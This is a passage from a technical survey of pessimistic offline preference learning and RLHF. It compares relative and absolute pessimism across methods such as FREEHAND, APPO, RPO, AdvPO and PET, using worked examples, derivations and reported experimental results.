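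Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting $v$ does not change the resulting policy. This is true for any single $\theta$, but here the subtraction happens inside the minimum over $\theta$, so it can change the policy. Suppose that action 0 has an estimated lead of 0.3 and the radius is 0.5. With $v=0$, the deductions for actions 0 and 1 are about 5.02 and 5.00, and action 0 wins by 0.28. These large deductions nearly cancel, so the learner acts almost as if its estimate of the difference were exact. With action 1 as the reference, action 0 scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and action 1 scores zero, so action 1 wins.

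A suggested rule of thumb is to set $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, so that the data cover more policies well. This choice improves the bound, but with many prompts there may be no policy whose average feature vector is $v$. The improvement guarantee then fails, because it needs a policy that scores exactly zero under every $\theta$. If $v$ is the average feature vector of a reference policy, the objective is relative pessimism, and the shortfall bound for that policy is zero.

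Zhu and colleagues also require the weights in $\theta$ to sum to zero, which fixes the level in some problems. If there is only one state and each action has its own weight, the hidden reference is then a uniformly random choice, as in the coin-flip row of the table.

### FREEHAND

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to any class of reward functions. The data are $N$ pairs of trajectories, each with a label for the preferred one. A trajectory $\tau$ is a full sequence of states and actions, or a prompt with its whole answer. The first trajectory in each pair comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$. The reward $r(\tau)$ may depend on the whole trajectory and lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The paper's algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps.

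1. Find the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded preferences most probable.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-probability for those preferences is within $\zeta$ of the best. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$.
3. Return the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big(J_r(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ under $r$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is any known distribution over trajectories. The basic version assumes known transition probabilities. A second version also estimates them and takes the worst case over the plausible ones.

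To say how well the data cover a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient for pairs. Write $e_r(\tau)=r^\star(\tau)-r(\tau)$ for the error of $r$, where $r^\star$ is the true reward. The coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}[e_r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e_r(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[(e_r(\tau^0)-e_r(\tau^1))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

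The numerator is the error in the predicted reward difference between the target and the reference. The denominator is the typical error in the predicted reward differences within the recorded pairs. Adding a constant to $r$ changes neither. Without the reference term, a reward function that was wrong only by a constant could have a positive numerator and a zero denominator, which would make the coefficient infinite even for the policy that collected the data.

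Their main theorem sets $\zeta$ to a constant times $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \text{constant}\times C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The proof first shows that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward. Because of pessimism, the shortfall is then at most the error in the target's predicted lead, when that lead is predicted with the reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ that makes it smallest. By the definition of $C_r$, this error is at most $C_r$ times the typical error on recorded pairs, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

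The factor $\kappa$ reflects how much harder it is to learn from choices than from scores. It is one divided by the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if $r_{\max}=1$ and about 150 if $r_{\max}=5$. The number of comparisons the bound requires grows with $\kappa^2$, so it is almost 900 times larger in the second case. It takes a lot of data to distinguish a five-point gap, where the better answer wins 99.3% of the time, from a six-point gap, where it wins 99.8% of the time.

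The coverage requirement is also stricter than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data need to cover only the individual steps of a good policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that when feedback is on whole trajectories, step-by-step coverage is not enough for any algorithm, even if the reward is a sum over steps. The largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

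They generally recommend setting $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$, one of the two distributions that produced the data. The coefficient is then at most the square root of the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target and its probability under $\mu_0$, so the reference adds no coverage requirement. If no trajectory is more than 25 times as likely under the target as under $\mu_0$, the coefficient is at most 5. The learned policy also does at least as well as $\mu_1$. By symmetry, $\mu_0$ would work too, so if two different models wrote the answers in each pair, using the better model as the reference gives the stronger guarantee.

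The learner can estimate the average reward under $\mu_1$ from the recorded trajectories. This adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the floor is no longer exact. ATAC, which compares a policy with recorded actions, has a similar sampling error.

### Identifiability or robustness?

FREEHAND's objective has the same form as relative pessimism, except that the uncertainty is about the reward rather than the whole model. But Zhan and colleagues call its likeness to ATAC "superficial". They subtract the reference because comparisons measure only differences in reward, whereas Cheng and colleagues subtract it to guarantee improvement over the behaviour policy.

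We can test this claim with the original improvement proof. If some policy in the class generates $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, that policy scores zero under every reward function, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged. The learned policy's true average reward is then at least the reference's, as long as the set contains $r^\star$. The proof holds whatever the designer's reason for subtracting the reference.

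Zhan and colleagues obtain the same floor from their theorem, because $C_r$ is zero and the shortfall disappears when the target is the reference itself. They give this as a reason to choose $\mu_1$, so their advice already rests partly on robustness. The direct proof shows that the floor also holds for any $\zeta$ larger than theirs, which is the robust improvement that Cheng and colleagues wanted from ATAC.

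The reference must still meet different requirements for the two purposes. Any fixed distribution removes the shift, even one that no policy could produce. Suppose a designer builds $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ only from recorded treatments after which the patient recovered. Some of those patients recovered by luck, which no policy can guarantee. Subtracting this reference still makes the worst case well defined, but the learned policy may do worse than the reference. To serve as a floor, the reference must come from a policy that the learner could choose. FREEHAND's theory assumes a search over all policies that can depend on the past, which include whatever policies collected the data. A neural network of limited size may not be able to reproduce those policies.

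Zhan and colleagues are therefore right about the motives, but the resemblance is more than "superficial", because the same subtraction gives both results whenever the reference is achievable. A relative guarantee is also the only kind available when learning from preferences, since guaranteeing a reward of at least 3 is meaningless until someone decides which answer scores zero.

The guarantee concerns average reward, and a policy with higher average reward can still be preferred less often. Suppose a new policy's answers score 6 points higher than the reference's on 20% of prompts and 1 point lower on the rest. Its average reward is 0.4 points higher, but under the Bradley-Terry model it wins only about 41% of comparisons, so a majority vote would favor the reference.

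The reward is whatever explains the choices of the people who compared the answers. If they favoured long or flattering answers, the floor applies to a reward that also favours such answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach the model about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

### An adversary that neural networks can train

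FREEHAND's search over the whole set is intractable for general reward classes. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard limit with a penalty and training the policy and the reward function against each other. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) develop a similar idea into an algorithm, APPO, with its own guarantee. They set the reference to the policy $\mu$ that collected the data and describe the objective as the performance of $\pi$ relative to $\mu$.

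APPO uses the performance difference lemma to replace the adversarial reward function with a critic $f$, which minimises

$$\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f_h(s,\pi)-f_h(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big(r_f(\tau^0)-r_f(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big)\Big|.$$

The sum runs over the steps $h$ of an episode, and $r_f$ is the reward function under which $f$ would be the exact action value of $\pi$. The first term is ATAC's relative term. The second penalises the critic when $r_f$ and the estimated reward $\hat r$ give different reward gaps between two trajectories. Because this term depends only on gaps, shifts in the reward do not affect it. The resulting critic is nearly the same as ATAC's, although ATAC was designed for robust improvement rather than for learning from comparisons.

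The improvement argument carries over to APPO with an error term, which is derived here. Because $\hat r$ is only an estimate, the true action values now incur a penalty of $\lambda$ times the average error of $\hat r$ on the gap between two recorded trajectories. Apart from other sampling and optimisation errors, the learned policy can therefore fall short of $\mu$ by at most that amount. The error of $\hat r$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs, so the penalty goes to zero as $M$ grows if $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt M$. As with ATAC's $\beta$, it is safer to set $\lambda$ too low than too high.

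Kang and Oh's guarantee against the optimal policy requires $\lambda$ to be somewhat larger than a coverage coefficient that the user does not know. Under their theorem, reducing the error tenfold then takes 100 times as many comparisons, the same rate as FREEHAND. It also takes 10,000 times as many unlabelled trajectories, while the version of FREEHAND for unknown transitions needs only 100 times as many. Kang and Oh accept this weaker rate in exchange for a method that can be run in practice.

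Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight Meta-World tasks, using the true reward to generate 500 or 1,000 preference labels per task, each comparing 25-step segments. They chose these datasets because learners trained with wrong rewards fail on them, which avoids the survival instinct that Li and colleagues found in other benchmarks. The closest baseline gave the same kind of reward model to implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method that trains without an adversary.

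Across the 16 cases, APPO succeeded 55% of the time on average and the baseline 50%, and each did better in eight. The gaps in some cases were much larger. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall and the baseline 0.3%, but at sweeping an object APPO succeeded 27% of the time and the baseline 87%. None of the baselines was an absolute version of APPO, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reference. In a follow-up, *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) say that existing algorithms for this problem are either intractable or prone to unstable training, and they propose a simpler method.

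### Preferences that no reward explains

All of these methods assume that people's choices follow some reward function. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gives the standard counterexample, in which people always prefer answer a to b, b to c, and c to a. No reward function can score a above b, b above c, and c above a. Cycles like this can also arise when a majority vote combines the preferences of people with different tastes.

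A learner can instead work directly with $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This removes the problem of reward shifts, because a win rate of 60% is already on a fixed scale. But a win rate needs an opponent, so the reference returns in another form. The natural relative objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ P(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

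where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of preference functions that fit the data. Against itself, the reference wins exactly half the time under every $P$. The improvement proof therefore works with one half in place of zero, and the learned policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference if $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true preferences.

Beating the reference in comparisons guarantees less than earning more reward than it does. If a policy earns 0.4 more reward than the reference, its lead over any third policy is also 0.4 larger than the reference's. With cyclic preferences, a policy can beat the reference and still do worse against a third policy. Suppose a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. If the reference always answers b, the learner switches to a, which beats b but loses to c, which b would have beaten. If the learner then takes each new policy as its reference,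 it moves from a to c and then back to b, even though each policy is guaranteed to beat the one before it.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this dependence on one opponent by looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons with any opponent. Such a policy always exists when the preferences are known. When they are uncertain, the obvious pessimistic version is

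$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, show that this objective can reward the behaviour that pessimism should prevent. In their example, people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and nobody has compared answer 3 with anything. If the learner always gives answer 1, the adversary replies with answer 3 and assumes that people prefer it, so the worst-case win rate is zero. The learner's best policy is to give answer 1 half the time and the untested answer 3 the other half, which guarantees a win rate of 25%. If people in fact always prefer answer 1 to answer 3, a policy that always gives answer 1 would beat this mixed policy in 75% of comparisons.

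A fixed reference avoids the problem because the opponent cannot switch to answers outside the data. If the reference gives answers 1 and 2 equally often, always giving answer 1 is certain to win 75% of comparisons with it, while answer 3 might lose every time, so the relative objective picks answer 1.

Gupta and colleagues propose a compromise in which the opponent may be any policy that the data cover well. For every such policy $\pi$, their learned policy satisfies

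$$P^\star(\hat\pi\succ\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $P^\star$ is the true preference function, $C$ limits how poorly the data may cover an opponent, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the preference functions in $\mathcal{P}$ disagree on pairs drawn from the data. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the learned policy wins at least 46% of its comparisons with every covered policy.

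This covers many opponents at once, but it no longer guarantees a floor of exactly one half. A larger $\mathcal{P}$ increases $\varepsilon$ and weakens the bound, whereas the guarantee against a single fixed reference stays at one half however large $\mathcal{P}$ is. In simulations with three answers, Gupta and colleagues found that restricting the opponent worked consistently well when one answer was rare in the data and people disliked it. When people favoured the rare answer, a method without pessimism could do better.

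*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the opponent unrestricted but defines the set of preferences differently. It starts from an estimated win probability for each pair of answers. An adversary may change these probabilities as long as the total change, summed over all pairs, is at most $\rho$. The worst-case win rate is then a guaranteed minimum against any opponent and any preferences within that limit. Without the paper's regularisation terms, this minimum cannot exceed one half, because the opponent can always copy the learner.

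A single budget for all pairs works poorly when some pairs have been compared far more often than others. Ahmed and colleagues measure change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If nobody has compared two answers, the estimated win rate of one over the other might be 50%, while the true rate could be anything up to 100%. Allowing for this requires a budget of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But the same budget also lets the adversary lower a win rate of 99% to about 72%, even if that rate comes from thousands of comparisons.

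## How does the reference enter the training of language models?

Most RLHF systems already use a reference, but only in a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the model it started from. Relative pessimism instead subtracts the reference's reward from the new policy's reward before taking the worst case. Only this subtraction leads to a guarantee of improvement. Papers use the name "reference policy" in both cases, and several methods combine the penalty and the subtraction.

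### A penalty and a subtraction

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats. Standard RLHF takes a single reward estimate $\hat r$ and maximises $J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the KL penalty.

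Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The reward model correctly scores A at 1 but scores B at 2, when B's true reward is 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy with the highest penalised score gives B 45% of the time. Its estimated reward is 0.35 higher than the starting model's, but its true reward is 0.35 lower. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the drop in true reward to 0.13, but no finite $\beta$ removes it.

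The penalty does limit how much true reward the policy can lose. If the true rewards span a range of $R$, Pinsker's inequality bounds the loss by $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.45 in this example. But when the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, the bound is larger than $R$ and therefore uninformative, and language models often move further than that from the reference in training.

Now add the same penalty to relative pessimism, with the same reference in both places:

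$$\max_\pi\ \left\{\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}.$$

The improvement proof needs only one more term. The reference scores zero because both parts vanish, so the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ scores at least zero, and its worst-case gain must cover its penalty. If the set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, it follows that

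$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the learner accepts a policy 10 nats from the reference only if its reward is at least half a point higher than the reference's. The drawback is that the learner rejects policies whose gain is smaller but just as certain.

In standard RLHF, the same steps prove only that $J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\ge J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. This bound is on the estimated reward, so it guarantees a true improvement only if the reward model overstates the gain by no more than $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Adding the penalty to absolute pessimism doesn't give the floor either, because the reference's value is then its own worst-case reward instead of zero.

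In the example, suppose the set contains both the reward model's estimate and the true reward. Any move towards B lowers the true reward, and any move towards A lowers the estimated reward, so the relative learner keeps the starting model.

### When the anchor and the reference differ

Many methods anchor the penalty to the starting model but subtract the reward of something better, such as the answers people preferred. Let $\pi_0$ be the anchor and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy whose reward is subtracted. The reference now has to pay a penalty too, so the guarantee weakens to

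$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_0)\big].$$

The subtracted term can be large. If the reference always gives the same 100-token answer, and the starting model gives each token a probability of one half, the divergence is 69 nats. With $\beta=0.05$, the new policy could be 3.5 points worse than the reference.

The chosen policy isn't guaranteed to be as good as the starting model either. Suppose the preferred answers are 1 point better than the starting model's, but the data are also consistent with a lead of 3 points. The starting model's worst-case score relative to the preferred answers is then −3, so another policy with the same worst-case score could be chosen. If that policy is in fact 3 points worse than the preferred answers, it is 2 points worse than the starting model.

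### From a subtracted reward to a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use separate policies in this way and arrive at a very simple training loss. (Their names are the other way round. They call $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the baseline and $\pi_0$ the reference.) Instead of a hard uncertainty set, they charge each reward function for fitting the comparisons poorly:

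$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from $\pi$, $y_{\text{ref}}$ comes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the average negative log-probability of the recorded preferences under $r$. A larger $\eta$ means more pessimism.

The first step is to swap the maximum and the minimum. The inner problem then asks for the best policy under a known reward function, and the KL penalty gives it a unique solution:

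$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The penalised reward of this policy is $\beta\ln Z_r(x)$, which leaves

$$\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\ln Z_r(x)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_r(x)$. Substituting this for $r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ cancels the two copies of $\beta\ln Z_r(x)$. What remains is $-\beta\ln\pi_r(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$ plus a term that training cannot change. $Z_r$ also cancels in $\mathcal{L}_D$, which depends only on the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt. The final objective is

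$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the reference answers. The second is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular 2023 method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Some earlier methods also added a supervised loss to preference training, but without this justification.

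Without the subtracted reward, $\beta\ln Z_r(x)$ would not cancel, and shifting the reward could lower the objective without limit. The $\ln Z_r(x)$ term also couldn't be computed from $\pi_r$ alone, because shifting a reward function doesn't change its best policy. An absolute version of RPO would therefore need a convention about which answer scores zero.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, presents a closely related method. It adds the value function to the reward model's fitting loss. The sign of this term makes the learner pessimistic, for fixed datasets, or optimistic, for collecting new comparisons.

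### What the supervised loss adds to DPO

DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities compare. Training can reduce the loss while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO's $\beta$ only rescales each example's gradient, whereas the supervised loss changes its direction.

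Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the only data point is a preference for the first over the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second answer has probability zero, regardless of how the other two share the remaining probability. One solution gives the first and third answers half the time each, so its average reward is 0.5, less than the starting model's 0.675. The supervised loss rules this out by pushing the first answer's probability to 1.

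The improvement proof also shows how large $\eta$ needs to be. Because the true reward $r^\star$ may fit the data slightly worse than the best-fitting function, the guarantee loses one more term (the derivation is not in the paper):

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\mathcal{L}_D(r^\star)-\min_r\mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big].$$

A lemma from Liu and colleagues bounds the bracket by $3\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/N$ with high probability, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class. With 60,000 comparisons, $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)=50$ and $\eta=0.005$, the term could reach half a point. It is therefore safer to set $\eta$ too high than too low.

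Their main theorem bounds how far RPO can fall short of any policy the data cover. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but its constants are large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coverage coefficient is 2, the bound for the same dataset is about 1.2, while the largest possible shortfall is 1. The recommended $\eta$ is about 0.01 in this case but 0.000006 if rewards range up to 5, so in practice users have to tune it.

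Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires a condition on the reward class. Linear reward functions satisfy it, but neural networks of fixed size may not.

### RPO against DPO

Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They used the preferred answers in each dataset as the reference answers. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each win rate below. It also scored MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, which are standard tests of chat models.

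| Measure | Mistral model | Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| RPO's win rate against DPO | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| RPO's win rate against the starting model | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| DPO's win rate against the starting model | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| MT-Bench score, RPO / DPO | 7.38 / 7.28 | 7.92 / 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate adjusted for length, RPO / DPO | 23.3% / 21.2% | 15.5% / 15.4% |

RPO is slightly ahead in every comparison. With 150 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate is about 8 points, so win rates of 56% and 54% are not clearly better than 50%. In tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding, a variant of RPO scored 49.9% on school mathematics, compared with 45.3% for DPO, and roughly matched DPO on two of the other four measures.

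Liu and colleagues also found that the preferred answers kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, which they read as evidence of less over-optimisation. But the supervised loss raises those probabilities, so they would probably have stayed higher even if the answers had not improved.

### Measuring uncertainty in the reward model

RPO doesn't compute how uncertain any particular reward is. Other methods do, and the theory is clearest for linear rewards. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use nearly the same objective as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, with a reference policy's average features as the vector they subtract. Their bound on the shortfall from the reference is therefore zero for any radius. This is useful in their setting, where some labels are corrupted or deliberately randomised for privacy, because noisier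 labels require a larger radius.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) adapts the linear approach to neural networks. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the embedding $e(x,y)$, and its last layer multiplies this by a weight vector $\hat w$ to get a score. The method, AdvPO, treats only the last layer as uncertain. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around $\hat w$, with its size set by $b$, and it is narrower in directions where the data contain many embeddings.

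With such a set, the worst case has an exact formula. Let $M$ be the sum of $e\,e^\top$ over all answers in the data, plus a small stabilising term. The worst case lowers the estimated score by

$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},\qquad g=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}[e(x,y)] & \text{absolute form}\\[2pt] \mathbb{E}[e(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[e(x,y_{\text{ref}})] & \text{relative form.}\end{cases}$$

The absolute form penalizes a policy for the distance of its average embedding from the origin, a point with no particular meaning, while the relative form uses the distance from the average embedding of the reference answers.

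Both forms are less cautious than a separate penalty on each answer, which most earlier methods used. Suppose the reward model may overrate long answers and, by the same error, underrate short ones. A policy that gives both kinds equally often faces no net risk from this error, because no single reward function overrates both. Separate penalties would still lower the policy's score for both kinds of answer.

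The matrix $M$, however, adds up individual answers, although comparisons only give information about the differences between them. In Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's example, two answers with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are compared 100 times. AdvPO's formula implies that each answer's own reward is known to within $0.1b$, but the comparisons give no information about the weight of the shared first feature. The set can therefore be too small in directions that the comparisons don't measure. The relative form avoids the problem if the policy and the reference have the same average value of the shared feature.

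### The one direct test

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with a version that drops the reference answers, which makes its pessimism absolute. This is the most direct comparison of the two forms among the language-model experiments discussed here. They used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and two datasets, Anthropic's HH dialogues with an assistant and the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. The reference answers were again the preferred ones, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 discouraged the policy from moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted on pairs where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie.

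| AdvPO's opponent | HH, 200 prompts: wins / losses | TL;DR, 100 prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Ensemble with a penalty on each answer | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and here it trusts a single reward estimate.

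On HH, the relative form won 73 comparisons and lost 61, a gap that could easily be chance. On TL;DR, it won 74 and lost 17, which is unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference answers, which were good on TL;DR but of mixed quality on HH.

Some of the 57-point gap between the relative and absolute forms may have nothing to do with pessimism. In the third row, where PPO also gets the reference answers, AdvPO's lead on TL;DR shrinks from 57 points to 16. In theory, both versions of PPO are the same, because with a single reward estimate, subtracting the reference answers' scores leaves the best policy unchanged. Nobody compared the two versions directly, and leads of this kind need not add up, but the subtraction seems to make training easier, perhaps because it removes differences between prompts that only add noise.

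On TL;DR, AdvPO beats its absolute version by the same margin as it beats PPO. This is consistent with absolute pessimism adding nothing to PPO on that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the reference helps if its true average reward is positive. This condition depends on where zero is set on the reward scale, since adding a large enough constant to every reward makes any reference's average positive. The improvement proof doesn't need this condition. A poor reference lowers the guaranteed minimum performance, but the guarantee still holds.

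The test also doesn't measure robustness to a badly chosen radius, because Zhang and colleagues chose $b^2$ from four values using validation scores and compared only the resulting policies. In a separate simulation, with a larger reward model in place of people and no KL penalty, PPO's true score rose and then fell, while AdvPO's score stayed high and its policy stayed close to the starting point. This shows that pessimism can replace the KL penalty, but the simulation did not include the absolute version.

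### Dropping the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, went further and argued that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to solve

$$\min_r\max_\pi\ \big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_D(r),$$

where $\beta$ now weights the fit to the data, as in ATAC. The policies in the inner maximum are all best-of-$n$ samplers that draw from the same fixed model. For a given reward function, the best such sampler is the one that uses that function to choose. So the inner problem needs no training, and only the reward model changes from step to step. Afterwards, any algorithm can maximise the finished reward model.

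PET picks the reward function before the policy, and CQL loses its guarantee at the pessimistic extreme because it uses the same order. A small example, derived here, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the data establish that answer a is 1 point better than b but include no comparisons with c. The reference gives each answer a third of the time, and $n$ is large.

If c scores below a, the sampler picks a. Raising c's score then helps only the reference, so the adversary raises it. If c scores above a, the sampler picks c, and the adversary lowers c's score. The worst reward function therefore gives a and c the same score, and the sampler picks between them at random. If b is worth 0 and c is really worth −5, the sampler earns −2 on average and the reference −1.33. The policy with the best worst-case gain would keep c's probability at one third and move b's probability to a, which guarantees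 a gain of a third of a point over the reference.

A KL penalty anchored to the same reference would break the tie in the same way, by leaving c's share unchanged. Liu and colleagues rely on the penalty at this step because it gives each reward function a unique best policy. Xu and colleagues prove a bound like theirs without the penalty, but the example suggests that such a bound needs another way to break ties.

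Their experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model on TL;DR. A larger language model judged how often the trained model's summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model used by PPO | With KL penalty: win rate, distance | Without KL penalty: win rate, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2%, 9.2 nats | 7.2%, 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0%, 11.6 nats | 40.8%, 114.0 nats |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse but the pessimistic one did not. PET found a good policy 114 nats from the starting model. Under the relative objective with a KL weight of 0.05, a policy that far away would have needed a guaranteed gain of at least 5.7 points, so a penalty of that size would probably have excluded it.

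But PET's best result was only 0.6 points above that of ordinary RLHF with its penalty. In head-to-head comparisons with six other models, including the starting model, PET won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. The gap was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and the next best method, DPO, scored 95.0.

The same experiments also tested RPO independently, and it scored below DPO on both tasks, with 34.0% against 38.8% on summaries and 93.5 against 95.0 on reviews. They used a smaller model and different tasks than the original experiments, so they don't refute the small lead over DPO that RPO had there, but that lead may not carry over to other settings.

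Xu and colleagues did not test an absolute version of PET. They compared PET with training that uses the usual anchor, a KL penalty, so this comparison does not test relative pessimism against absolute pessimism.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also replace the KL penalty. They noticed that answers which exploit the reward model lie unusually far from the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal space, so they penalise that distance. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism. But the starting model's own answers also lie some distance from their centre, so the starting model is penalised too. A policy can then score higher than the starting model by giving more typical answers instead of better ones, and the improvement proof does not apply.

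### Ensembles and their zero points

Before these methods, researchers usually represented uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where they disagreed. The simplest pessimistic rule gives each answer the lowest score it receives from any model. This works only if a score of zero means the same thing in every model, which training on comparisons does not ensure.

In this invented example, three models score three answers to one prompt. The first number is the raw score, and the second is that score minus the reference answer's score.

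| Model | Reference answer | Answer A | Answer B |
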